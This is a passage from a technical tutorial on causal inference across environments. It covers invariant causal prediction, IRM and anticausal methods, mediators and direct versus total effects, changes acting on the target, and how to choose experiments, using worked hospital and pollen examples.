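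Wang and Veitch also show what happens when the method does not match the structure. In their simulation, the label causes two features. One agrees with the label 75 percent of the time in every environment, while the other agrees 80 to 95 percent of the time in training but 10 percent in the test. When they also varied the label's frequency, IRM kept using the unreliable feature, and in one of the two cases where the features disagreed, its prediction matched the unreliable feature. IRM worked once they reweighted the records so that both labels were equally common in every environment.

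The same correction was harmful when the reliable feature caused the label. Without reweighting, IRM found the right predictor, but with reweighting it learned to ignore both features. Before reweighting, the cause agreed with the label 75 percent of the time in every environment. Afterwards, it agreed 61 percent of the time in two training environments and 72 percent in the other two, so reweighting had made a true cause unstable. Wang and Veitch say that IRM users routinely balance the labels this way, often without reporting it. Anyone judging a feature selected by such a method should therefore check whether the training data were reweighted.

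The uncertainty about direction extends to Colored MNIST, the set of tinted digit images that Arjovsky and colleagues used to demonstrate IRM. They derived each label from the shape of the digit, reversed a quarter of the labels at random, and then coloured the digits so that colour usually matched the label in training. So the shape causes the label and the label causes the colour, yet Wang and Veitch describe the task as anticausal. Both descriptions fit the data because the labels are equally common in every environment. For the same reason, Arjovsky and colleagues accept that a method that compares features among images with the same label could in principle solve the task as well as IRM.

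### Methods for anticausal data

Some recent methods assume that the target causes the features. Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of diagnosing disease from chest X-rays taken at different hospitals. Their method first learns a representation that captures the influence of both the disease and the hospital. It then derives a second representation from the first, with a penalty if the second's average for patients with the same diagnosis differs between hospitals. On Camelyon17, a set of medical images from several hospitals, the method reached 84.4 percent accuracy, compared with 65.5 percent for the best competing method. Because the method assumes the causal direction, this improvement doesn't show that the direction is right.

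Anticausal structure also makes unlabelled data more useful. Suppose a new hospital knows that 14 percent of its patients have the symptom but has not diagnosed anyone. If the sensitivity and false-positive rate are still 0.9 and 0.1, the prevalence p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.14, so it is 0.05, and Bayes' rule then gives a 0.321 chance of disease for patients with the symptom. If the symptom caused the disease, knowing the share of patients with it would not help estimate how likely it was to do so. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) proves that, for parametric models, unlabelled data from the new environment always help anticausal prediction and never help causal prediction.

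Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, use unlabelled data to estimate the directions in which environments disturb the features. They do not need labels for this if the target causes the features, because disturbing a feature does not affect the target. Their method then penalizes predictors that are sensitive to changes in those directions.

For example, let Y have variance 1, and let two symptoms each equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1. The best forecast gives each symptom a weight of 1/3 and has an expected squared error of 0.33. If the average of the second symptom differs between environments but that of the first does not, a strong penalty removes the second symptom, leaving a forecast of half the first symptom, with an error of 0.5. In a new environment that raises the second symptom by 3, the original forecast's error rises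 to 1.33, while the penalized forecast's error stays at 0.5. However, if the average of Y changed, both symptoms would shift, and this could not be distinguished from a disturbance to both using unlabelled data. Saengkyongam and colleagues tested their method on a physical experiment with a light tunnel and on monitoring how much blood the heart pumps per beat.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, also try to learn the causal structure. They measure how badly a representation violates each of Wang and Veitch's three forms of invariance, and give the most weight to the form with the smallest violation. On simulated anticausal data, the method chose the right family in 68 percent of runs with 500 samples and 95 percent with 5,000. On data simulated from published causal networks, it did so in 75 to 95 percent of runs. The method assumes that the environments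 vary enough to tell the three families apart.

When the environments do not vary in that way, the method can still strongly favor one answer. On Colored MNIST it chose the anticausal family in 92 percent of runs, which Behnam and Wang count as correct. But the digit shapes and labels have the same distribution in both training environments, so a representation based on shape satisfies all three forms of invariance. The data therefore cannot show whether shape causes the label or the label causes shape, and the 92 percent must come from something else in the training.

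The results on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, are a further reason for caution. The method chose the anticausal family when Behnam and Wang left out the paintings or the sketches, and the confounded-descendant family when they left out the photographs or the cartoons. Yet whether an object's identity causes its picture cannot depend on which pictures are left out. The researchers found that none of the three forms of invariance held exactly in these data, and they describe each choice only as the closest fit.

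## Checking for mediators

A stable feature may influence the target only through another variable. If the data include that mediator, each can pass the invariance test on its own, and ICP then returns no causes. If the mediator works differently in one environment, the feature can fail the test even though it is a real cause.

### A chain from dose to blood pressure

Suppose X is a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug, M is the drug's concentration in the blood, and Y is the fall in blood pressure, each measured from its average. The equations are M = 2X + N_M and Y = 3M + N_Y, and both noise terms have variance 1. The dose affects blood pressure only through the concentration, so X is an indirect cause of Y and M is the only direct cause. Raising X by 1 raises M by 2 and therefore Y by 6.

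Hospitals A and B differ only in the variance of the dose, which is 1 in A and 4 in B. Hospital C prescribes the same doses as A, but its patients take the drug with food that halves absorption, so M = X + N_M there.

| Set | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Variance of Y is 46 | Variance of Y is 154 | Variance of Y is 19 |
| {X} | Slope 6, residual variance 10 | Slope 6, residual variance 10 | Slope 3, residual variance 10 |
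| {M} | Slope 3, residual variance 1 | Slope 3, residual variance 1 | Slope 3, residual variance 1 |
| {X, M} | Coefficients 0 and 3, residual variance 1 | Coefficients 0 and 3, residual variance 1 | Coefficients 0 and 3, residual variance 1 |

With data from A and B alone, {X}, {M} and {X, M} all pass. {X} and {M} have no feature in common, so ICP returns nothing, although both are causes. This fits the rule from Mogensen and colleagues described earlier, because A and B differ only in the dose, not in how M arises from it. An analyst who tested only the dose would see a slope of 6 in both hospitals. She could correctly conclude that the dose matters, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it acts directly.

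Once the data include C, {X} fails because its slope falls to 3. {M} and {X, M} still pass, so ICP correctly returns M. But the dose is still an indirect cause, and as Peters and colleagues point out, indirect causes need not be invariant. In hospital C, raising the dose by 1 still lowers blood pressure by 3, instead of 6. The dose is also the only one of the two variables that a doctor can set directly.

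The change in slope does mean that an estimate from one hospital may not apply in another. Pooling equal numbers of patients from A and C gives a slope of 4.5, which is wrong for both hospitals.

### Why the mediator removes the coefficient on X

The *total effect* of X on Y is the change in Y when someone raises X by 1 and everything else responds as it normally would. The *direct effect* is the change when someone raises X by 1 while holding M fixed. In hospitals A and B, the total effect is 6 and the direct effect is 0. If the dose also affected Y without going through M, so that Y = dX + 3M + N_Y, the direct effect would be d and the total effect d + 6. The coefficient on X in a regression of Y on X and M estimates d, so the zero coefficient in these hospitals is correct for the direct effect and consistent with a total effect of 6.

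The dose's effect disappears after adjusting for concentration because, among patients with the same concentration, those on higher doses must have absorbed the drug less well. In hospital A, the best guess of the dose from the concentration is 0.4M, which leaves 0.2X − 0.4N_M unexplained. Since Y = 6X + 3N_M + N_Y, the covariance of Y with this remainder is 0.2 × 6 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so the effects of the higher dose and the poorer absorption on Y cancel exactly.

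A zero coefficient on X once M is included does not prove that M is a mediator, because the coefficient can also be zero when M is a common cause of X and Y. Suppose instead that M has variance 5 and influences both X and Y, with X equal to 0.4M plus noise of variance 0.2. This model can reproduce hospital A's data exactly, including the slope of 6 on X and the zero coefficient once M is included, but changing X would not affect Y. Data from an environment that disturbs X can distinguish the two models. If extra noise raises the variance of X to 4, the slope of Y on X falls to 1.5 in the common-cause model but stays at 6 in the mediator model.

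Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) warn in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* that a hidden common cause of the mediator and the target can distort the coefficient on a treatment, even when the treatment is randomized. For example, let M = 2X + H + N_M and Y = 3M + 2H + N_Y, where H is unmeasured and has variance 1. The dose X has no direct effect on Y, but regressing Y on X and M gives X a coefficient of −2. If X had a direct effect of 2, its coefficient would be 0, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that all of its effect passed through M.

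ICP also gives the wrong answer in this example. The slope of Y on M is now 3.33 in hospital A and 3.11 in B, so {M} fails. {X} and {X, M} pass, so ICP returns the dose as a direct cause. As noted earlier, hidden common causes can lead ICP to return an indirect cause.

Huber and colleagues propose testing both assumptions at once. They assume that treatment is random given the measured background variables, then check whether the outcome is independent of treatment given the mediators and those variables. This is the invariance test with the treatment in place of the environment label. Rejection means that the treatment has another route to the outcome, that the mediators and the outcome share a hidden cause, or both. They rejected the joint hypothesis in two randomized experiments, one on therapy for maternal depression in Pakistan and one on social norms about women's employment in Saudi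 Arabia. The result doesn't show which assumption failed, but either failure would make the usual estimate of the mediated effect unreliable.

Direct and indirect effects do not always add up as simply as in the chain. Suppose a treatment triggers an enzyme and works only when that enzyme is present, so that M = X and Y = X × M, where X is 0 or 1. The total effect is 1. The direct effect is 0 if we hold the enzyme at its untreated level and 1 if we hold it at its treated level. A report of "the direct effect" should therefore state the level at which the mediator was held.

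### Which set answers which question

| Question | Features to include | Answer in hospitals A and B |
|---|---|---|
| How much would raising the dose change Y? | X and any common causes of X and Y, but no mediators | 6 |
| How much of that change bypasses M? | X, M, and any common causes of Y and either of them | 0 |
| What will Y be, given a measured concentration? | M | 3M, with error variance 1 |
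| What will Y be before anyone measures the concentration? | X | 6X, with error variance 10 |

M is the safer predictor for forecasts in a hospital where absorption might differ, since its slope is 3 in all three hospitals. An analyst choosing a dose needs the total effect in the hospital where it will be given.

Knowing the direct causes is not enough to determine total effects. In an earlier example, X2 = X1 + U and Y = X1 + X2 + noise. Both features are direct causes with a coefficient of 1, but raising X1 by 1 raises Y by 2, because half the effect passes through X2. Reading the coefficient on X1 as its total effect would understate that effect by half, even though the set of direct causes is correct and perfectly stable.

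Medical researchers make this mistake often enough that listing all the coefficients from one regression and reading them as comparable effects has a name, the "Table 2 fallacy". *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* credits Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland with popularizing the term in 2013. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* works through a case in which education affects occupation, both affect income, and all three affect health. If there is no unmeasured confounding, a regression of health on all three gives the total effect of income, but only the part of occupation's effect that bypasses income and the part of education's effect that bypasses both. Estimating the total effect of education requires a regression without the other two. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes more generally that estimating the effect of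 a different exposure usually requires a different model.

### When nobody measured the mediator

If hospitals A and B had recorded only doses and blood pressures, the equation for Y would be Y = 6X + (3N_M + N_Y), and X would count as a direct cause of Y, because whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the model. If they had also recorded how much of the drug reached its receptors, M might turn out to be an indirect cause too. An analyst who reports a direct cause should therefore say which other variables were recorded.

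The requirement for hidden causes that Peters and colleagues set out does not cover this case, because the environments act on the dose, which influences the hidden M. The result on missing mediators from Borriero and colleagues, mentioned earlier, does cover it. Their proof substitutes the mediator's equation into the target's:

1. The target is Y = f(X, H, N_Y), and the hidden mediator is H = g(X, N_H).
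2. Substitution gives Y = f(X, g(X, N_H), N_Y), which contains only measured features and noise.
3. If no environment acts on H or Y, the functions and the noise distributions stay the same. If the noise is also independent of the measured causes, those causes form an invariant set.

The idea was tested on simulated data with two targets, eight features and three hidden variables. One hidden variable carried the effect of X3 to the first target, and another carried the effect of X2 to the second. The third was a common cause of both targets. In the second environment, the noise in the features was multiplied by random factors, while the noise in the targets and hidden variables stayed the same. The procedure found the expected set of X1, X2, X3 and X5 in 92 percent of 50 runs. X2 and X3 belong in that set only because their mediators were hidden. The effect of X3 on the first target is 3,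 the product of the effects at the two steps of its path, 2 and 1.5.

This result is good, but the conditions were favourable because no environment affected a hidden step. The procedure also lacks ICP's guarantee against false causes, because it chose one set from those that passed, using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra features.

In Hospital C, the environment does act on the hidden step. Without M in the data, the slope on the dose changes from 6 to 3 and no set passes, so ICP returns nothing. If absorption instead became more erratic, and the variance of the mediator's noise N_M rose from 1 to 4, the slope would stay at 6 but the residual variance would rise from 10 to 37. {X} would then fail a full test of invariance even though the effect of the dose on blood pressure had not changed.

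A badly measured mediator is also partly hidden. Suppose the laboratory's reading W equals the true concentration M plus an error of variance 1. In hospitals A and B, regressing Y on X and W gives coefficients of 3 on X and 1.5 on W, so the dose appears to have a direct effect of 3 when it has none. In hospital C, both coefficients are 1.5. No set of predictors passes across all three hospitals, although M would have passed if it had been measured exactly.

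### Treatment effects when some features are consequences

An analyst may know which treatment she cares about without knowing which of the other variables come after it. Adjusting for all of them is risky even when none is a mediator. Suppose a treatment T raises Y by 1, and a later measurement C equals T + Y plus noise, where the noise in Y and in C each has variance 1. A regression of Y on T gives the correct effect of 1. Adding C to the regression changes the coefficient on T to 0, although the direct and total effects are both 1.

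De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments*, present a method called RAMEN that uses several environments to avoid such variables. It searches for a set of covariates that meets either of two conditions. Given the set, the average treatment must be the same in every environment, or the average outcome must be the same within both the treated and the untreated group. It then adjusts for that set. The first condition leads to the causes of the treatment and the second to the other causes of the outcome, and adjusting for either is enough to remove the influence of common causes. The researchers prove that the method recovers the average total effect in each environment if four conditions hold:

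- No measured variable is a mediator between the treatment and the outcome.
- The data include all the direct causes of the treatment or all those of the outcome, and the average of that variable given its direct causes is the same in every environment.
- The environments vary enough that any set that passes predicts the treatment or outcome exactly as its direct causes would.
- For all values of the selected covariates, patients in each environment have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated.

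The dose example shows why the method has to exclude mediators. The search for causes of the outcome would find M, and adjusting for M would give an effect of 0 instead of 6. The search for causes of the treatment avoids this, because a mediator is a consequence of the treatment. When De Bartolomeis and colleagues added a mediator to their simulations, RAMEN still beat its competitors when the treatment's mechanism was stable. When only the outcome's mechanism was stable, RAMEN usually selected the mediator, so its error rose sharply.

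In the version published at the ICLR conference, De Bartolomeis and colleagues state that with mediators present, the method still estimates a direct effect, the effect when the mediator is held at its natural level. In their revised version, they say more cautiously that interpreting the result requires further assumptions about the mediation. The caution is justified, since a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome would distort the direct effect too.

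They also applied RAMEN to records of 4,642 births to estimate how much smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight, using the four quarters of the year as environments. Earlier research suggests a reduction of 200 to 250 grams.

| Method | Estimated reduction in birth weight |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 275 grams |
| Adjusting for all 20 covariates | 158 grams |
| An earlier method based on IRM | 183 grams |
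| RAMEN | 215 grams |

Only RAMEN's average falls within the expected range, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 25 grams across runs that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison with full adjustment is also less impressive than it looks, because one of the covariates was an indicator of low birth weight. That is a coarse version of the outcome, and anyone who knew what the column meant would have left it out.

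## Checking whether an environment acts on the target

An environment that acts on the target itself changes the mechanism relating the target to its direct causes, so a true cause can fail the invariance test.

In the running example, Y = X + N_Y and Z = Y + N_Z, and in environment A every noise variance is 1. Suppose that in a second town, an unrecorded irritant in the air raises everyone's inflammation by 2, which adds 2 to N_Y. In a third town, doctors running a trial use a drug to set each patient's inflammation to a level drawn at random with mean 0 and variance 2.

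| Set | Environment A | Irritant adds 2 to Y | Doctors set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Mean 0, variance 2 | Mean 2, variance 2 | Mean 0, variance 2 |
| {X} | Intercept 0, slope 1 | Intercept 2, slope 1 | Intercept 0, slope 0 |
| {Z} | Intercept 0, slope 0.667 | Intercept 0.667, slope 0.667 | Intercept 0, slope 0.667 |
| {X, Z} | Intercept 0, coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | Intercept 1, coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | Intercept 0, coefficients 0 and 0.667 |

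The irritant moves the mean of Y − X from 0 to 2, so {X} fails even though pollen affects patients as before. The other three sets fail too. In the trial, pollen no longer influences inflammation, and the slope on X drops from 1 to 0. Inflammation produces the symptom score in the same way in all three places, since regressing Z on Y always gives a slope of 1 and a residual variance of 1.

With data from only A and the trial, the empty set and {Z} pass and {X} fails. An analyst who tested only single features would therefore choose the symptom score over the pollen. ICP returns nothing, because the empty set passes. The two sets pass because the doctors matched the usual spread of inflammation. If they had drawn levels with a variance of 5, the slope on Z would have been 0.833 and no set would have passed.

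### When only the target's noise changes

In the example described earlier, which Arjovsky and colleagues use to introduce IRM, the environment acts on the target more mildly. X1 causes Y, which causes X2, and the variances of X1 and of the noise in Y both double from 10 to 20 between environments. The last two columns of the table give the results that two kinds of test would produce for each set with unlimited data.

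| Set | Variance 10 | Variance 20 | Whole distribution | Mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Variance of Y is 20 | Variance of Y is 40 | Fails | Passes |
| {X1} | Slope 1, residual variance 10 | Slope 1, residual variance 20 | Fails | Passes |
| {X2} | Slope 0.952, residual variance 0.952 | Slope 0.976, residual variance 0.976 | Fails | Fails |
| {X1, X2} | Coefficients 0.091 and 0.909 | Coefficients 0.048 and 0.952 | Fails | Fails |

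No set is invariant in the full sense, so Arjovsky and colleagues call ICP's comparison of residual distributions unsuited to the example. IRM requires only that the same prediction rule be the best one in every environment. For squared error, the best rule is the conditional mean of Y, which is X1 in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore allow environments to change the target's noise variance within a finite range, as long as the target's mean given its direct causes stays the same. In real problems, they argue, noise levels vary without affecting the best prediction.

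Other methods differ on this point. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* also compares conditional means, while *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) assumes that the target's noise has the same variance in every environment, which rules out the IRM example. The term "fixed mechanisms" can also mislead, because *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) applies it to environments where the functions stay the same, even when the noise changes.

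When we test only the mean, the empty set now passes alongside {X1}. The two sets have no feature in common, so ICP would return nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude the empty set because it predicts poorly, but choosing the passing set that predicts best is risky, since that rule chose {X, Z} in the running example.

More effects also pass the test of the mean. Patel points out that invariance of the mean is strictly weaker than invariance of the whole distribution. If the noise in X2 were also doubled, as in the earlier case, all four sets would pass the test of the mean and fail the full test.

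The spread around the mean can also differ between environments even when the mean is stable. When X1 is 0, the forecast for Y is 0 in both environments, but the chance that Y exceeds 5 is about 6 percent in one and 13 percent in the other. A doctor who treats patients above a threshold would need to know about this difference. The weaker test doesn't help with the irritant or the trial either, because the mean itself changed in those cases.

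### What ICP reports when the true causes fail

If no set passes, the original version of ICP returns nothing. Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, instead return every feature, because no passing set gives a reason to exclude any of them. The same data can yield no causes or all of them, depending on the version, so an analyst should check how many sets passed before reading the output. If some sets pass but share no feature, the environments may be too similar. If none passes, either an assumption is false or the test gave a wrong result.

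A wrong set can also pass, especially in small samples. Suppose the IRM example had 100 records per environment. A comparison of variances at the 5 percent level would reject the empty set about 93 percent of the time, and {X1} equally often. A comparison of slopes would reject {X2} only about 14 percent of the time, because X2 is a close copy of Y. ICP would then usually return X2, an effect of Y, as the only direct cause of Y.

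Proposition 5 in the paper by Peters and colleagues limits such errors. It is the result mentioned earlier, that the features common to all invariant sets are direct or indirect causes of the target even if hidden variables have made the direct causes fail. It has three assumptions:

- A structural causal model without feedback loops generates the target, the features and any hidden variables.
- The environment label E is an extra variable in this model. It influences every variable on which an environment acts, and nothing influences it.
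- The data are faithful to the model, so every independence follows from its structure.

The proof represents influences as arrows and traces the paths between E and Y. A path is blocked at a variable if two arrows on the path point into it, unless the analyst has conditioned on that variable or one of its effects.

1. Under faithfulness, a set is invariant exactly when conditioning on it blocks every path between E and Y.
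2. Suppose an invariant set contains features that do not influence Y. Choose one of them, W, that influences no other member of the set.
3. Remove W. If both arrows on a path point into W, the path is now blocked there. If an arrow leaves W, the path cannot follow arrows all the way to Y, which W does not influence, or to E, which nothing influences. It must therefore reach a variable downstream of W where two arrows meet. Neither that variable nor its effects are in the set, so the path is still blocked.
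4. Repeat until only causes of Y remain. The remaining set is still invariant, so the features common to all invariant sets must be causes.

If an environment acts directly on Y, no set of features can block the arrow from E to Y. Peters and colleagues note that no set is then invariant, so the proposition predicts an empty output for this kind of error. But the proposition assumes unlimited data, and with 100 records ICP could still return X2. The proposition also does not cover the trial, because matching the usual spread of inflammation violated faithfulness. Nor does it cover hospitals that admit patients by their symptoms, because a feature then influences the environment label.

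Simulations suggest that this protection is weak in practice. Du, Xiang and Soloveychik (2023), in *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable*, generated 200 datasets, each with five environments of 300 records. The environments shifted the target and changed the coefficients of all its direct causes. ICP never recovered the full set of direct causes, and its output was free of other features in only 30.5 percent of cases, or 43.5 percent when the environments also shifted four features. Any empty output would have counted as free of other features. In the remaining cases, the output included at least one feature that was not a direct cause, though some of these may have been indirect causes, which Proposition 5 allows.

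### Allowing for a few affected environments

Peters and colleagues suggest a fix for cases where an analyst believes that at most V environments acted on the target but does not know which ones. The analyst tests whether a set of variables is invariant in each group that leaves out no more than V environments, and rejects the set only if it fails in every group. The group of unaffected environments is among those tested, so the true causes still pass at least 95 percent of the time when each test uses the 5 percent level.

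For example, take environments A and B from the running example, plus the town with the irritant, and let V = 1. The sets {X} and {X, Z} pass because they are invariant across A and B. The empty set and {Z} fail in every pair of environments, so ICP correctly returns X.

The drawback is that a wrong set is ruled out only if it fails in every group. If B were a town just like A, leaving out the town with the irritant would leave two identical environments, and every set would pass. With two environments and V = 1, each group is a single environment, so every set passes and ICP never returns anything. With ten hospitals and V = 2, there are 45 groups of eight, so each wrong set has 45 chances to pass by luck. The guarantee also depends on V being large enough. A national guideline that changed treatment everywhere at different times could easily affect more hospitals than the analyst allowed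 for.

### Learning from a change in the target

A change in the target's mechanism can also help identify its causes. Suppose an infection in a second environment makes patients three times as sensitive to pollen, so Y = 3X + N_Y, and nothing else changes. {X} fails the ordinary test because the slope of Y on X rises from 1 to 3.

The change also affects the symptom score, since Z is an effect of Y. The best forecast of Z from X is X in environment A and 3X in the second. The best forecast of Y from X and Z is 0.5·X + 0.5·Z in A and 1.5·X + 0.5·Z in the second. In both, the forecast of Y equals half the forecast of Z plus half of Z. *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* (2022) calls this kind of stable relation the invariant matching property. With it, an analyst can forecast Y in a new environment before measuring Y there, because fitting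 the forecast of Z takes only data on X and Z. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (2022) notes that the same model covers shifts such as the irritant's if the intercept is treated as the coefficient on a constant.

Du and colleagues use the property to find direct causes. If inflammation also depended on smoke, and the infection changed smoke's coefficient too, a forecast of Z that left out smoke could not match the change in the forecast of Y. The direct causes are therefore the features that appear in every matching forecast. The proof assumes that relations are linear, that the environments change only the target's coefficients, and that the target has at least one effect among the features. It also assumes that the coefficient of every direct cause changes, because a cause whose coefficient stays the same can go undetected.

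With real data, a single false match could remove a true cause, so Du and colleagues count how often each feature appears and keep those above a chosen cutoff. In the simulations where ICP did badly, the direct causes appeared more often than all other features in about 80 percent of datasets. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these data met their method's assumptions but violated ICP's.

They also tried the method on measurements of signalling molecules in cells. The target was the protein MEK1/2, and two of the three environments acted on it. ICP rejected every set. The new method gave the most votes to Raf, the known direct cause, with 200 to 600 records per environment, but not with 700. Even with 200 records, Raf appeared in only 46 percent of the matches, although in theory a direct cause should appear in all of them. The result is encouraging, but the method should not get worse with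 more data if its assumptions hold.

Mey and Castro (2024), in *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, take a simpler approach that does not need an effect of the target. They fit a separate regression in each environment, let the coefficients differ, and test only whether the residuals have the same distribution. The residual variances in the infection example are as follows.

| Set | Environment A | Infection triples the effect of X | Result |
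|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 2 | 10 | Fails |
| {X} | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| {Z} | 0.667 | 0.909 | Fails |
| {X, Z} | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

X, the true cause, is the only feature common to all the passing sets. Pollen exposure has the same distribution in both environments, so all the information came from the change in the target. Mey and Castro prove that, under some conditions on the features, sets missing a direct cause fail for almost all values of the coefficients and noise variances. Their method has the same guarantee against false causes as ICP. One of their examples is a search for the causes of a disease across countries, where poor health care in some countries makes a bad outcome more likely for people with the same risk factors.

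The method still requires the target's noise to have the same distribution in every environment, which they call arguably their strongest assumption. The IRM example violates this assumption. The next table shows whether {X} passes each test when one environment is A and the other changes Y in one of four ways.

| What happens to Y | Whole distribution | Mean only | Separate regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
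| Its noise rises by 2 | Fails | Fails | Passes, if each has its own intercept |
| Its noise variance doubles | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The effect of X triples | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Doctors set it at random, with variance 2 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An analyst who knows what kind of change took place can choose a suitable test. Trying every test and keeping the one that gives a convincing answer would invalidate the error guarantee.

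### A new treatment policy at one hospital

For each environment, the analyst should ask whether anything changed that affects the target other than through the measured features. Sometimes the answer is clear, as in the yeast experiment, where Peters and colleagues knew which gene each strain lacked. Even there, they list unintended changes to other parts of the network as a possible source of errors.

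This is harder to check when the environments are hospitals. Suppose one of ten hospitals adopts a new policy for patients with pollen allergies. If the policy only adds air filters to the wards, it affects inflammation through the pollen that patients breathe, and it makes the test more informative. If it only introduces a new symptom form, it does not affect inflammation, and it could reveal that Z is an effect. But if the policy gives every patient an anti-inflammatory drug that nobody records, it acts on the target, and the true cause can fail the test.

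If the drug is recorded, it becomes a measured feature, T, and the analyst can test {X, T}. This helps only if other hospitals also use the drug. If every patient at this hospital takes it and nobody elsewhere does, T is another label for the hospital. No patient here then has the same values of X and T as a patient elsewhere, so the analyst cannot use the test to check whether the drug explains the difference.

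The data sometimes show that a change affected the target other than through the features. If pollen exposure has the same distribution in two hospitals and inflammation does not, then exposure alone cannot explain the difference. Kivva and colleagues start with this comparison when looking for the part of their linear model that changed. Usually, though, a new policy changes some features as well as the target.

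Suppose the slope of inflammation on pollen is 1 in every hospital, with a residual variance of 1. At the hospital with the new policy, average pollen exposure is lower by 1 and average inflammation is lower by 2. Two explanations fit equally well:

- **The policy acted on the target.** Filters lowered exposure by 1, which lowered inflammation by 1, and an unrecorded drug lowered it by another 1. The effect of pollen is 1.
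- **The policy acted only on exposure.** The effect of pollen is 2. Patients who exercise outdoors breathe more pollen but have less inflammation for other reasons, which reduces the slope within each hospital to 1.

For the second explanation, let X = H + U and Y = 2X − 1.5H + N, where H is outdoor exercise and H, U and N are independent normal variables with variances 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2. If the filters lower the mean of U by 1, this model gives the same distribution of exposure and inflammation in every hospital as the first explanation. {X} fails under both explanations. But lowering exposure by 1 somewhere else would reduce inflammation by 1 if the first explanation is right and by 2 if the second is. Data from more patients would not help to decide between them.

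Some methods try to learn which mechanisms changed. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes Joint Causal Inference, which adds the environments to the causal graph as variables and looks for the features that the environments influence. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), each variable has an instability parameter, the probability that its mechanism changes in a new environment. That model assumes that mechanisms change independently of one another within an environment. A hospital policy can easily violate this assumption, because the same decision may introduce both the filters and the drug.

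The hospital's pharmacy records would be more useful here than another statistical test. They would show whether patients started taking a new drug when the filters arrived, and whether any patients did not take it.

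## Choosing further environments that would separate the candidates

When two causal models fit every environment on record, data from more patients in the same environments won't distinguish them, as the barometer proof showed. Data from a new environment can, if the models predict different results there. So before collecting more data, the analyst should write down the rival models and work out what each predicts in every environment she could realistically find or create. She should then collect data from one where the predictions differ.

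### Two rivals over three variables

In the running example, the regression of Z on Y is the same in environments A and B, which suggests that the symptom score Z is an effect of inflammation. This evidence disappears if pollen also raises the score directly by making patients' eyes itch. Let the first model be Y = X + N_Y and Z = Y + 0.5X + N_Z, with both noise variances equal to 1. The slope of Z on Y is then 1.25 in A and 1.4 in B.

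In the rival model the score is a cause of inflammation, perhaps because seeing a bad score makes patients anxious and anxiety worsens inflammation. Its equations are Z = 1.5X + U and Y = 0.25X + 0.5Z + V, where U has variance 2 and V has variance 0.5. The two models give the same joint distribution of X, Y and Z however much pollen exposure varies, so they fit A and B equally well. The sets {X} and {X, Z} pass the invariance test under both models, so ICP returns X. X is a cause in both models, but the result leaves open whether Z is also a cause.

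| New environment | What to compare | Z is an effect of Y | Z is a cause of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town where pollen varies more | Slope of Y on X | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone breathes pollen at level 2 | Means of Y and Z | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Staff write a score of 2 on every form | Mean of Y | 0 | 1 |
| A drug holds inflammation at 2 | Mean of Z | 2 | 0 |
| A worse form adds noise of variance 3 to Z | Coefficients on X and Z | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.5 |

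The first two environments can't separate the candidates, even though the second is a perfectly controlled experiment. Of the others, changing the score is the cheapest. The drug acts on the target, which would spoil an invariance test, but it is informative if the analyst looks at how Z responds. Another advantage of the worse form is that ICP gives the right answer even if nobody knows what changed, because only {X} still passes if Z is an effect and only {X, Z} still passes if Z is a cause.

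A third rival model may require a second experiment. Suppose an unmeasured illness H raises both inflammation and the score, so that Y = X + H and Z = 1.5X + H + N_Z. If H has variance 1, this model also fits A and B. It makes the same predictions as the first model for the written scores and the worse form, so only the drug separates the two. Under the drug, the mean of Z would be 0 if H were responsible.

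### Using the passing sets to pick an experiment

With many features, nobody can write down every rival. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, use the list of passing sets to choose the next experiment. They assume that sets pass only because of the causal structure and not through a numerical coincidence, and that no experiment acts on the target. Under those assumptions they prove the following:

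- If an experiment acted on a direct cause, every passing set contains that cause.
- If an experiment acted on a direct effect of the target, no passing set contains that effect or anything it influences.
- The empty set passes exactly when no experiment acted on a direct or indirect cause.
- Every direct or indirect cause belongs to at least half of the passing sets.

A sensible next experiment therefore intervenes on a feature that belongs to at least half of the passing sets but not all of them. In the example above, X is in both passing sets and Z is in only one, so the experiment would intervene on Z.

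The earlier pollen example had five passing sets. The outdoor count P was in four of them, and home exposure X1 and work exposure X2 were in three each. If an experiment adds noise to X1, only {X1, X2}, {P, X1} and {P, X1, X2} still pass, and ICP returns X1. Adding noise to X2 as well leaves {X1, X2} and {P, X1, X2}, so ICP returns both direct causes. An experiment on P would not have ruled out any sets, because the original environments already disturbed P. The rule doesn't reveal this, since P is in most of the sets, so the analyst should also use what she knows about the environments.

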